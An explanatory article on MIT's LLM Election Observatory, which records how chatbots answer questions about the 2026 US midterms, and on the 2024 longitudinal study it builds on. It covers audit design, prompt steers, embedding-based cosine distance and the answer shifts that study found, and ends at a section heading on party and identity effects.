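# The LLM Election Observatory: MIT's tracking of chatbot answers about the 2026 US midterms

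## What is the LLM Election Observatory?

The LLM Election Observatory is a public website where researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) record how popular AI chatbots answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system that writes a chatbot's answers. Every few days, the researchers ask the chatbots the same questions, varying what they tell each chatbot about the person asking, such as where that person lives or which party they support. Visitors can pick a question and a date and read how a model responded.

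Midterms are the elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators. The result decides which party controls each chamber of Congress for the next two years, and so how much of the president's program can become law. In 2026, 36 states also elected a governor. The US has no national ballot. Voters in Ohio and Maine choose between different candidates under different voting rules, so the correct answer to even a simple question, such as "Who is running for Senate?", depends on where the voter lives.

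### The people and the dates

Three MIT professors lead the project. Adam Berinsky is a political scientist with more than 25 years' experience in survey design who has spent the last decade studying political rumors and misinformation, according to the Carnegie Corporation's profile *Adam J. Berinsky*. Chara Podimata teaches operations research and statistics at MIT's business school. Podimata's research concerns the social side of computing, particularly what happens when people adapt to algorithms that make important decisions about them, according to MIT Sloan's page *Chara Podimata*. Charles Stewart III works on the history of Congress and on measuring how well election systems perform, as described in *Charles Stewart, III* from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. In 2017 Stewart set up the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, which studies how officials run elections,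 according to MIT Political Science's *Charles Stewart II*.

Podimata had previously worked on *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which tracked a dozen models through the presidential campaign. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the researchers found the chatbots "sensitive to steering", meaning that their answers changed with what a prompt said about the user. In February 2026 MIT announced a one-year grant to Berinsky and Podimata to audit language models during the midterms. The announcement does not name the Observatory, but the people, subject and period match, so the grant very likely funds it. Podimata presented the earlier research at an MIT forum on 12 May, covered in MIT SHASS's *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*. By then the team was preparing a midterm audit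 with a redesigned questionnaire and advice from political scientists.

The New York Times covered the observatory on 10 September in Tiffany Hsu's article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*. MIT News presented the dashboard on 30 October in Abazorius's *Q&A* (2026). CNN followed with a video report, *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*, which MIT lists under 1 November. Election Day was 3 November.

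### Why the team built it

Berinsky told CNN that whether or not people say they trust AI, "they like what AI gives them, which is a single answer." Search results show several sources side by side, so readers can notice disagreements, but a chatbot merges its material into a few confident paragraphs. Berinsky worries that the average voter, who follows politics a little but not in detail, will get a definitive answer that "might be based on a different stew of information."

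Two neighbors could ask a chatbot about the same Senate race and get different accounts of it, and neither would have any reason to suspect this. This is less of a problem with newspapers and television advertisements because anyone can see them, while chatbot conversations are private. Podimata told The New York Times that AI is becoming part of how people make sense of politics, yet "we know relatively little about what that information environment actually looks like", or about how it differs by demographic group, political identity and place. At the forum in May, Podimata asked how the same chatbot responds to two different people and how it personalizes what it gives each of them.

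At the same forum, Stewart said the biggest danger from AI is chaos during and after an election, because a disputed result can lead to violence, MIT SHASS reported. This may be part of the reason the Observatory's questions cover election certification (the step in which officials formally confirm the results) as well as candidates and issues.

How much this matters depends on how many voters ask chatbots about elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, gives survey estimates ranging from 8% to 40% of US adults, depending on how the pollster asks.

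The project's two goals, according to MIT, are to understand how AI systems spread information and to understand how they shape political debate and voters' beliefs. A record of chatbot answers bears directly on the first goal, but the second is harder to study because the record contains no data on voters. In September, Hsu reported, the researchers thought it was too soon to say anything definitive about systematic bias or accuracy, and they were still working out how to analyze their data with statistical rigor. Berinsky nonetheless warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

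### From language model to chatbot

Given a passage of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Software picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. During training, a developer adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit a very large collection of text, then adjusts them further so that the model answers questions helpfully. The training data end at some date, so a model whose data end in January contains nothing about who won a primary election the following June.

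A chatbot is a product built around such a model. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The text that goes into a model is called its prompt. When somebody types "Who should I vote for in the Senate race?" into an app, that question is only a small part of the prompt. The app puts the developer's instructions, which users normally never see, in front of it. These instructions can set the tone, supply today's date and specify how the model should treat sensitive subjects such as elections. The app may also add details stored from the user's earlier conversations, a feature called memory. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that if a user once mentioned where they work, ChatGPT may factor that in when that user asks for voting advice.

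Many chatbots can also search the web. The app sends a query to a search engine and copies text from some of the results into the prompt, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This lets a chatbot name the winner of a primary held after its training. But the answer then depends on which pages the search returns, and these can change from day to day and from town to town.

Researchers can also go around the app. Developers sell direct access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's own program send thousands of prompts and save every reply. The researcher then controls most of what goes in: there are no memories of earlier chats, and none of the app's usual instructions unless the researcher writes some. This makes for cleaner comparisons, though the thing under test is no longer quite the product that voters use. (Voters also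 meet language models outside chatbots. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the research field, lists search engines, writing assistants and social media sites as other routes.)

Developers also use guardrails, which are rules, filters or trained habits that limit a model's answers on some subjects. Around elections, guardrails often make a chatbot refuse to recommend a candidate or predict a winner. A chatbot that refuses these requests may still not be even-handed in its other answers. Podimata and Cen (2025), in *AI Is Transforming Politics, Much Like Social Media Did*, attribute the refusals they saw in 2024 to strict guardrails. They argue that a model that won't name a likely winner can still affect a voter's picture of the race through what it presents as normal.

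### Why the same question gets different answers

Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently partly because they generally pick each next piece of text at random, in proportion to probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model has written "The issue that matters most to voters is" and gives "inflation" a probability of 60%, "immigration" 25% and "health care" 15% (invented numbers). About two in five users who sent the same prompt would then read that something other than inflation matters most. Each later word builds on the earlier ones, so a single early pick can change the content of a whole paragraph.

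The other reasons all involve changes to the probabilities. These change with the wording of the question, a remark such as "I am a Republican", a stored memory, a new set of search results or an edit to the hidden instructions. The developer can also replace the model. Developers announce some replacements and give them a new version number, but in 2024 Podimata and Cen saw answers to identical questions shift when no public release explained it. They suspect that developers adjust their models between releases.

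If a Democrat and a Republican receive different answers, the difference may have nothing to do with party, because two Democrats might have received answers that differed just as much. Researchers therefore have to ask the same question several times to see how much the answers vary when nothing about the user changes. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's test, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days of the campaign, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The difference between the two memory-off answers measures the variation due to chance, and memory matters only to the extent that turning it on produces a larger difference.

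### Audits, and why somebody has to save the answers

The Princeton test is an audit, a method in which outsiders send controlled questions to an AI system and analyze its answers without needing to see inside it. Social scientists used audits long before chatbots. To test for housing discrimination, for example, they send a landlord two applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the replies. Researchers can audit a chatbot in the same way by asking it a question twice and changing only what the user says about themselves.

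A single audit shows how chatbots answer at one point in time. To find out whether their answers change during a campaign, researchers need a longitudinal study, which repeats the same measurement over time. The questions have to stay fixed, or researchers couldn't tell whether a new answer came from a change in the chatbot or in the question. Even with fixed questions, the cause can be unclear. A different answer about who is ahead in Michigan might reflect a new version of the model or a new poll that turned up in a web search.

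A study like this has to collect chatbots' answers during the campaign because outsiders can't recover them afterwards. A chatbot writes each answer when the user asks, and any logs the companies keep are private. Asking the same question later doesn't help much. By then the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model and rewritten its hidden instructions, and a web search will return pages that include the election results. Even if none of this had changed, answers vary by chance, so a new one could differ from what a particular voter read in September.

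Podimata and Cen therefore argue that only "systematic audits and a clear paper trail" can show whether the companies' election safeguards work. They want developers to let independent researchers submit questions in bulk and keep the results. Metaxa and Engler (2026) similarly argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that without monitoring, neither policymakers nor the public can understand or influence how AI systems affect politics.

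Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, are a partial exception. A researcher who keeps a copy can run it again years later with the same questions and settings. This shows how the model tended to answer, but not what an app built on it told people at the time, because the download doesn't include the app's instructions or search results. The public can't do this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't release the models behind them.

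## How does the Observatory question chatbots, and what has it reported?

The Observatory's researchers designed their procedure to simulate how people across the country talk to chatbots, according to Abazorius. The team must have started collecting answers before 10 September, because it already had data to analyze when The New York Times covered the project that day.

### The questions

The fixed list of questions covers election certification, hot-button issues, predictions of the results and news coverage, among other subjects. How to judge an answer depends on the subject. State law sets out who certifies an election and by when, so anyone can check answers about certification against it. Questions about contested issues such as abortion have no single correct answer, so researchers can instead look at which arguments a chatbot puts first and which it leaves out. Nobody can check a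 prediction until officials have counted the votes, and when a chatbot refuses to make one, as some do, the refusal is the result. Answers about news coverage are likely to depend heavily on which outlets a web search turns up.

Kulp reported that after the 2024 study, Podimata wanted both election officials and political scientists to help design future surveys. The midterm project involves at least the political scientists, since Berinsky and Stewart are among its leaders.

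A fixed list of questions makes answers from different dates comparable. It also stops the researchers from adding a question in October because they have noticed that it produces a striking answer, which would make chatbots look worse or odder than they usually are. But the researchers also can't add questions to cover new events. If a candidate withdrew late in the campaign, the Observatory would capture what chatbots told voters about the withdrawal only if an answer to a broader question mentioned it.

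The Observatory runs its questions every few days, although MIT describes the dashboard as working "in real-time". Visitors read stored answers instead of questioning the chatbots live. If the runs were three days apart, for example, the team would collect about 18 sets of answers between the newspaper's article and Election Day. That is often enough to catch a change that lasts for weeks, but it could easily miss a brief error, such as a chatbot giving the wrong polling date on a Tuesday and the right one by Wednesday evening.

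### What the chatbots learn about the user

The dashboard uses the term "prompt steer" for a short addition to the prompt that tells the model something about the user, such as "I am a Republican". Abazorius lists location, party affiliation, identity "and other factors" as details that vary. Podimata's interest in how answers differ by demographic group suggests that "identity" covers characteristics such as age, race or sex, though MIT's introduction to the dashboard doesn't define the term.

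Location and party are different kinds of steer. A chatbot should name different Senate candidates to voters in Maine and Ohio, but the same candidates to a Republican and a Democrat in the same town. So a difference between two answers can be a sign that the chatbot is working properly or that it isn't, depending on the question and on which steer the researchers changed.

A researcher can tell a chatbot where somebody lives either by writing "I live in Ohio" in the prompt or by connecting through an Ohio internet address and letting the app work out the location. The second method can change which web pages a search returns even if the user never mentions a state. The phrase "prompt steer" suggests the first method but doesn't rule out the second.

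Either way, a script with no conversation history asks the questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that audits typically miss what a chatbot has picked up from a user's earlier conversations.

### One query, step by step

MIT published screenshots of the interface with its article. A visitor chooses a question or clicks "pick for me", then sets a steer, a model and a date to see how the model responded on that date.

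The question in the screenshot is about the "importance of and debate around tech regulation in the US, prior to 2026". Suppose a visitor chooses this question, the steer "I am a Republican", one of the chatbots and the date 1 October. (These settings, and the answers described below, are invented for illustration.) The visitor reads the answer, then changes only one of the four settings.

**Changing the date.** The visitor moves from 1 October to 20 October and finds that the answer has changed. The question covers only the period "prior to 2026", so nothing that happened during the midterm campaign should change the correct answer. The 2024 study also included questions whose answers should change only if the model did. The likely causes that remain are chance, a new version of the model, an edit to the app's hidden instructions and, if the chatbot searches the web, a different set of pages.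 For example, a search in late October may return an article written that week about the regulatory fights of 2025.

**Changing the steer.** The visitor then returns to 1 October and switches the steer to "I am a Democrat". The history of tech regulation is the same for both users. If the Republican's answer opens with complaints that social media platforms censor conservatives and the Democrat's opens with the market power of the largest companies, both answers may be accurate, but the users will come away with different ideas of what the debate was about. Apart from chance variation, any difference between the answers comes from the chatbot's response to the steer.

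The interface appears to show only one answer for each combination of settings, so chance differences are a serious problem for anybody who browses this way. For questions about the past, a visitor can partly address this by checking how much the Republican answers differ across several neighboring dates before comparing them with the Democratic ones. Runs a few days apart are close to being repeats of the same test, as long as the developer changed nothing in between. The steer is the likely cause if market power comes first in every Democratic answer and in none of the Republican ones, but probably not if the order varies within each party.

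**Changing the model.** The visitor keeps the question, steer and date the same and picks another chatbot. This shows what a voter would have read in a different app that day, but it doesn't isolate the cause of any difference between the answers, because chatbots differ in their training, their hidden instructions and the way they search.

Changing the question is less informative by itself, since different questions naturally have different answers, but it becomes useful when combined with the steer. A visitor could check whether party affects answers about hot-button issues more than answers about certification. Ideally, party wouldn't affect the certification answers at all, because the procedure for confirming a result doesn't depend on who is asking.

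Visitors can also use the stored dates to check whether a chatbot's treatment of the two parties changed during the campaign. They need four answers, one for each party on an early date and one for each on a late date. If both parties' answers became more cautious by the same amount, the developer probably changed something that affects everyone. If only the Republican's answer changed, and stayed changed in later runs, the chatbot has started to respond differently to the steer. A visitor who looked only at Republican answers couldn't tell these two cases apart.

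### Apps, sources and money

In introducing the dashboard, Abazorius doesn't name the "popular AI chatbots" or give the number of questions or steers. Abazorius also doesn't say whether the team uses the chatbots' apps or sends its questions through an API. The statement that the team runs its questions "through the chatbots" suggests the apps, but people often use "chatbot" for models accessed through an API too. If the team uses the apps, an update to a developer's hidden instructions could look like a change in the model.

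The Observatory also tracks how chatbots source their information, according to MIT's summary of the CNN report. This implies that at least some of the answers draw on web searches or include links, but it doesn't show whether the team queries the apps or the APIs, because developers offer web search through APIs too. A record of sources would help with Berinsky's worry that voters get answers made from different material. If a Republican and a Democrat ask the same question and the chatbot cites different outlets, the difference began with the search, whereas if it cites the same outlets but gives different accounts, the difference arose when the model wrote the answer. The summary doesn't describe how the team records sources, and links are an imperfect guide because a chatbot can cite a page while taking most of its answer from what the model learned in training.

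MIT's introduction doesn't mention a downloadable data set for other researchers. The dashboard lets the public inspect answers a few at a time, which is enough to check a particular example. Checking a general claim, such as that one chatbot favors one party, would require all the answers and the exact prompts.

The work is probably funded by a grant from the MIT Human Insight Collaborative, an initiative of MIT's president that supports research in the humanities, arts and social sciences. The title of the funded project describes language models as "intermediaries of democratic discourse". MIT announced that the initiative chose 25 of 75 proposals. Eight of the 25, including the election project, belong to a fund that pairs a researcher from the humanities, arts and social sciences with one from another part of the university.

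MIT hasn't stated the amount in its announcement. The fund awards at most $2 million a year across all its projects, according to MIT SHASS's *SHASS+ Connectivity Fund Projects*. As a rough guide, an even split among eight projects would be $250,000 each, though nothing suggests the fund splits its money evenly.

The grant runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027, ending almost three months after Election Day. That is long enough to cover the states' certification of results and the opening of the new Congress in January. If the team kept questioning chatbots, it could compare their answers about certification before and during the process.

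### What the team has reported

The team has been cautious about findings. The New York Times reported in a headline that answers "can vary by user", which is the most basic result attached to the project. That result is weak because answers should vary with where people live and will vary by chance anyway. It would matter more if answers varied with users' party or identity by more than chance, on questions where they shouldn't.

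According to The New York Times, the researchers weren't ready in September to make that claim or any other definitive one about bias or accuracy, and they were still developing their statistical methods. Their caution deserves considerable weight because they had seen the answers, and Podimata had already worked on a similar study in 2024. An odd pair of answers on the dashboard is therefore an example of what a chatbot once wrote, and the team wasn't yet treating such examples as evidence of a pattern.

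The analysis takes time because some differences between answers will appear by chance. If the team put 40 questions to five chatbots, once as a Republican and once as a Democrat (again, invented numbers), each run would produce 200 pairs of answers to compare. Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, about 10 of the 200 pairs would look significant in every run even if party made no difference. A visitor clicking around for something that looks wrong, or a journalist looking for a good example, is quite likely to land on one of these pairs.

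Eighteen runs don't amount to 18 independent pieces of evidence, because any quirk in how a chatbot answers a question will probably turn up in every run until the developer changes the model. Steers such as "I am a Republican" and "I usually vote Republican" describe much the same person but might draw different answers, so a study that used only one of them could mistake the effect of its wording for the effect of party.

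The team first has to turn the chatbots' written answers into something it can count. To show bias, it needs a measure of slant that people from both parties would accept as fair, and answers that lean the same way across many questions. To show inaccuracy, it needs a list of correct answers for each state. The election results now supply some of these, and anyone can compare the stored predictions with them. A chatbot that gave a losing candidate a 70% chance of winning wasn't necessarily wrong, and only a comparison across many races would show whether its percentages were accurate.

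Berinsky's advice to voters not to treat AI as a neutral source doesn't depend on proof that chatbots favor a party, though it may seem to go further than the data allowed in September. If a remark about the user can change an answer, and the user sees only one version, the user has reason enough to look elsewhere before relying on it. MIT's summaries of the press coverage contain no slant scores, error rates or ranking of chatbots to support the separate claim that chatbots lean systematically toward one side. Four days before the election, Abazorius was still asking whether a chatbot could sway a voter to switch parties.

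## How did the 2024 study before it collect and compare answers?

The Observatory's closest precedent is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. Sarah Cen, now at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work. Podimata is the only one of the study's seven authors who leads the Observatory. The team labeled every answer with the question, any wording added to it, the model and the date. Visitors to the Observatory's dashboard choose the same four labels.

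The two projects also share at least one question. In 2024 the team asked 17 questions, each about a different issue, and the one on tech regulation matches the question in the Observatory's screenshot except for the year. The Observatory may still compare answers differently.

### The questions

The researchers wrote 573 questions by hand and put each one in 22 forms, once plain and 21 times with a short addition, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Ten of the additions are instructions, such as "Please cite your sources." The other eleven identify the user by party (two), race or ethnicity (six) or gender identity (three). None gives the user's age or location. Leaving out location did little harm in a presidential race, where voters in every state choose between the same main candidates, but it would be a serious gap in a study of the midterms.

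The researchers opened some prompts with short, fixed sentences, such as "I am Hispanic," so that two prompts would differ in only one respect. They didn't expect real users to open with them. Their budget limited how many of these sentences they could use, because each new one meant another 573 prompts for every model.

Some of the 573 questions resemble what a voter might type, such as what a candidate's position on abortion is or which forms of ID voters need. But almost half ask for a forecast, and the largest single group, with 164 questions, asks the model to predict the results of exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted). A typical one asks what percentage of Trump voters will call crime the most important factor in their vote. The team used these partly because models answer them with numbers, which are easier to compare. An average over all the forecasts and campaign questions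 would mostly reflect answers to questions no ordinary voter would ask, but the study avoids much of this problem by reporting many results separately for each category.

Only four questions concern Congress: which party will win each chamber and which seats will change hands. The team therefore couldn't have reused the survey in 2026 by changing only the year.

The researchers took their list of issues from polls about what mattered to voters. *Changing Tunes*, another longitudinal study of political answers, instead bases its questions on real changes in regulation.

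### Telling a changed model from a changed campaign

The researchers divided the survey's 573 questions into two types. The answers to the 158 endogenous questions should change only if the model changes. The answers to the 415 exogenous questions may also change with events in the campaign.

On the economy, for example, the endogenous question is about the debate over the economy before 2024, which nothing in the 2024 campaign could alter. The exogenous question is "Which US presidential candidate do voters believe will handle the economy the best?" If a model with web search changes its answer to the exogenous question the day after a televised debate, the debate may be the cause, because the search would turn up new polls and articles. If its answer about the years before 2024 changes just as sharply on the same day, an edit to the model is the more likely explanation.

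The team added 32 baseline questions unrelated to elections, taken from published tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. These help distinguish a general update from a change aimed at elections, such as a new guardrail.

| Which answers shift | Likely cause in a model without web search | Likely cause in a model with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, endogenous and exogenous | A general update to the model | A general update to the model or its search tool |
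| Endogenous and exogenous, but not baseline | A change aimed at election topics | A change aimed at election topics |
| Exogenous only | A change that mainly affects questions about the current campaign | Events in the campaign, or a change to the model |

A model without search can't learn about a debate or a new poll, so a lasting shift in its answers must come from a change on the developer's side, whichever type of question the team asked. The division between question types is therefore mainly useful for studying models that can search.

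The survey classifies a question about procedures for preventing fraud in the 2024 election as endogenous, yet a court ruling in September could change the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that some answers may not follow the pattern their labels suggest.

The timetable also limits how precisely the method can date a change. To save money, the team asked the baseline questions and 113 of the endogenous questions, which ask models about their own policies and habits, only once a week, so only the other 45 endogenous questions could show on which day a model had changed.

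The survey originally covered Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden withdrew on 21 July, and the researchers added Kamala Harris two days later. They kept asking about Biden until the end to avoid breaking the series, so the study includes months of answers comparing him with the two nominees after he had withdrawn.

### Collecting the answers

The study collected answers almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024, a week after Election Day. On a full day, it sent each model about 10,000 prompts. *Peering inside political AI*, an account from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), puts the total at more than 16 million responses.

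The study covers 12 models. Eight had no internet access: four of OpenAI's GPT models, three of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The ninth, from the AI search company Perplexity, had search built in. The team made the other three by adding a search tool to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These versions write a query, read what Google returns and search again if needed before answering. Researchers can compare the same model with and without search to see what search contributes. However, the team built its own search tool, and the search feature in a company's app may pick different pages and use them differently.

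The pipeline also sent the questions directly to Google Search and saved the results for comparison. For each search, the team set the location to one of five states, chosen at random, so that no single state would skew the results.

All the models came out before July 2024, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. For OpenAI and Google models, the team requested whichever version the company was offering under the model's name at the time, so a public update could change GPT-4o's answers halfway through the study. For Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team had to request a version with a fixed date, which should have stayed the same throughout.

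The researchers told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer and cut every answer off after 128 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In English, 128 tokens come to a little under 100 words, so an answer could meet the word limit and still be cut off. This was a bigger problem for the models with search, which often began by restating what they had to find out and ran out of room before answering. Because such openings resemble one another, these models could look steadier than they were.

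A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each next piece of text. The team set it to zero for most models, so they chose the most likely piece every time. The team used 0.1 for the three models with the added search tool because, with no randomness, a model that failed to use the tool might fail the same way on every retry.

Zero temperature removes most chance differences between answers, though the researchers still saw small fluctuations they couldn't explain. It also hides how close a choice was. In the earlier example, a model naming voters' top issue gives "inflation" a 60% probability and "immigration" 25%. At zero temperature it always writes "inflation". If the probabilities shift to 43% and 42%, the answer stays the same, but if they then shift to 42% and 43%, it changes to "immigration". The answers therefore don't show how much the model's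 probabilities have changed. Chatbot users, who usually get some randomness, would have seen "immigration" more often after each shift.

The researchers spent $33,482, including $13,779 on Anthropic's models, the largest share. OpenAI and Google also donated credits worth $11,300, and the researchers say the donors had no influence over the design or analysis. Even with the credits included, each response cost less than a third of a cent, not counting the researchers' time. Podimata told Kulp that the method "should become a staple of every election happening in the US". At these prices, a university group could afford the queries needed to do that.

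### Why the team didn't use the apps

The researchers sent all their prompts through APIs. They knew what this cost them, since most people use the apps, which can answer differently.

They give two practical reasons. Most chatbot apps limited how many messages a user could send, and the survey had more than 12,000 prompts. The apps also tailored answers to a user's past chats, and in 2024 the researchers found no straightforward way to turn this off. An app that had received "I am a Republican" might still use that information after the script sent "I am a Democrat." One day's questions could also affect the next day's answers, which would ruin a study of change over time. The team could have avoided this by opening new accounts every day, but decided this would cost too much.

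These reasons are convincing for a survey of that size in 2024, but weaker for a shorter list of questions asked every few days, like the Observatory's. They also don't rule out smaller studies of personalization, such as the Algorithms+Elections Project's memory test.

### Turning answers into distances

The team used a small, fast language model to convert each of the 16 million answers into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The team used embeddings because there were too many answers to read, and because counting changed words would treat "the race is close" and "the contest is tight" as very different.

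To compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, the researchers calculated their cosine distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the first number in *u* by the first in *v*, doing the same for every other position, and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the distance. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

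For example, if each answer were represented by two numbers instead of 384, one answer might be (1, 0) and another (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both arrows have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

To follow a model over time, the team averaged the embeddings of all its answers to one question and measured how far each day's answer lay from that average. If the embedding is (1, 0) on three dates and (0.8, 0.6) on a fourth, the average is (0.95, 0.15). The first three answers lie about 0.01 from it and the last about 0.12, so the change stands out on a graph. The team then averaged the distances over all the questions in a category. They used only the plain form of each question for this analysis.

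The method can miss a lasting change that happens halfway through the study period. If the model's answer is (1, 0) on two dates and (0.8, 0.6) on the next two, the average is (0.9, 0.3). All four answers are then about 0.05 from the average, so the graph is flat even though the answer changed. In the 2024 data the halfway point was 17 September, so a clean, lasting change around that date would be the hardest to see. Whether the line rises or falls also has no meaning by itself, because it depends on which version of the answer was more common over the whole period. The researchers warn against reading much into the size of these distances.

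Comparing steers is simpler because it needs no average over time. For a given model, question and day, the team measured the distance between two answers, such as the answer to a Republican and the answer to a Democrat. Campaign events can't explain a gap between answers from the same day. The researchers left the ten instructions out of this analysis because a one-sentence answer will differ from a paragraph regardless of who is asking.

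The researchers sent each prompt only once per round, so they could not directly measure how much answers to the same prompt vary. Instead, they looked at questions about the election process, such as when the election takes place, for which the user's identity should hardly matter. A gap between the answers given to Republican and Democratic users on other subjects means more if it is clearly larger than the gap on these questions.

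### What a distance can't show

Cosine distance shows that an answer changed, but not whether it became less true or less fair. If a chatbot changes "polls close at 8 p.m." to "polls close at 9 p.m.", the embedding may hardly change, yet a voter who relies on the new answer could arrive too late. Conversely, in early September the study's measure picked up a change in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares, even though both versions made the same error of treating Harris's nomination as unsettled.

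The distance between two answers also doesn't show which party the change favors. Telling a model "I am a Republican" could make its answer more favorable to Republican positions or more critical of them, and both versions could be equally far from the answer it gives without that statement. Measuring slant requires judging the content of the answers. In 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project used AI judges to score each answer by which party it favored.

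The 2024 team used a similar method for its questions about which candidate was "most honest", "most divisive" and so on. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read each reply and gave it five scores between 0 and 1 for how strongly it pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, somebody else or no clear answer. This captures content that an embedding obscures, but it relies on one language model to interpret another's replies correctly.

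The researchers also released the dataset publicly, so anyone can apply a different measure to the original answers, though these stop at 128 tokens.

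## What did the 2024 study find?

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* covers models that developers released before July 2024 and have since replaced. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024, after the survey had begun. The results therefore can't show how current chatbots treat a Republican or a Democrat, but they do show what kinds of effect a study like the Observatory's can detect and how easily researchers could misread those effects.

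The team ran four analyses, which it presents as illustrations of what the data can show. They cover changes over time, the effect of steers, the traits that models linked to each candidate, and the election results implied by the models' exit-poll predictions.

### Sudden changes in the answers

The researchers first looked at six models without web access, so the news couldn't affect their answers. On 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, some of these models' answers shifted suddenly and didn't shift back, which the researchers call a step change.

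The researchers can explain only the October step. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI switched the model it offered as "GPT-4o" from a version dated May to one dated August, and the step appears only in GPT-4o's results. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real update, though how well it does so depends on how the researchers group the data. When they pool the question categories, they report the step only for GPT-4o with search.

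The 3 September step affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions, but not in questions about the election process. On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on exogenous questions, which campaign events might affect, but not on endogenous ones. This model had no web access, so the news can't have directly caused the shift.

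The changes in wording were mild. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favorable opinion of Harris and 51% an unfavorable one, and called this a net unfavorable rating. The next day, its comment after the prediction referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception." On 24 September, the same model refused to estimate vote shares by income. On 25 September, it added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. This change matters more than the one about Harris, because a voter who asked on 25 September would have learned something about the race.

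The researchers call such shifts statistically significant because similar small differences appear across many questions, but they warn that the bands around the lines in their graphs aren't confidence intervals in the usual sense. The better evidence is that the new wording persisted from day to day.

### Did the models change, or the study's software?

Podimata and Cen suspect the developers made unannounced adjustments. A change in the study's own software could also explain what happened on 3 September, though this is an inference from details in the paper and not one of its findings.

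If the developers caused the shift, Anthropic and OpenAI must have changed something on the same day. Both might have tightened their election guardrails on 3 September, the day after Labor Day, when US campaigns traditionally intensify. But the affected models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team had requested a fixed version of it. Anthropic could still have changed something around the model, such as a filter.

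Two other details suggest that the study's software may have been the cause. First, the team switched to a different version of Perplexity's model on 3 September. Somebody may have edited the study's code to make the switch, and the same edit could have changed how the program sent prompts to other models.

The second is that the team used one software library to query the plain models and another for the versions with search. GPT-4o's answers to exogenous questions shifted on 3 September in the plain version but not in the search version. If OpenAI had changed GPT-4o itself, both versions should have shifted. However, the length limit cut off many of the search version's answers, which may have hidden a small change.

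Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers show no step, which is some evidence against a software change, since the team queried it through the same library as the other plain models. However, its answers varied so much from day to day that a small step might not stand out. A software change might also have affected the questions about the election process, though factual questions, such as when the election takes place, leave less room for rewording. On balance, a software change in the study seems at least as likely as simultaneous changes at two companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shift on 24 September raises a similar doubt, since the team was still using the same fixed version.

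Anyone can investigate this further with the public dataset, starting with whether the answers to the baseline questions also shifted in early September. A future study could make this easier to check by logging every change to its code and sending a few prompts each day through a second program that nobody edits.

### Unexplained variation

Answers also fluctuated from day to day without settling into a new pattern, even though the team had set the models' randomness to zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than most, while Claude 3 Haiku was among the steadier models.

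For example, the team asked Gemini about recent stories that might affect Biden's chances. One answer covered Biden's approval ratings and an investigation into his son Hunter's business dealings. A later answer covered classified documents, Biden's age and the economy. Neither reflected what was happening in the campaign, so the difference didn't come from new information. But the two answers would have given a voter different ideas of Biden's main problem.

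The researchers rule out deliberate randomness, news and model updates as causes, but do not identify the cause. Rounding is a likely contributor. Companies' servers process many prompts together, and how they group them can affect rounding in a model's calculations, slightly changing the results. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which word the model picks next when two are almost tied.

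Answers from models with search often varied more, as expected if they were picking up news. For example, the team asked which candidate voters thought would handle the economy best. In the days before 15 September, Gemini with search described the election as "still a long way off", though it was about seven weeks away, and reported that recent polls favored Harris. Over the next few days, it sometimes reported that most voters preferred Harris and sometimes that they were split.

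Gemini's answers without search were more consistent but not more reliable. On 14 August and many other dates, it cited "a recent poll" in which 40% of voters preferred the Democratic candidate on the economy and 35% preferred the Republican. It couldn't look up a recent poll, so it must have drawn the figures from older training text or made them up.

Not every change in the search models came from the news. Answers from GPT-4o with search changed abruptly around 11 and 12 October on both endogenous and exogenous questions. The researchers think this could be because more of its answers were incomplete from about that time.

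### What happened when users stated their party or identity?

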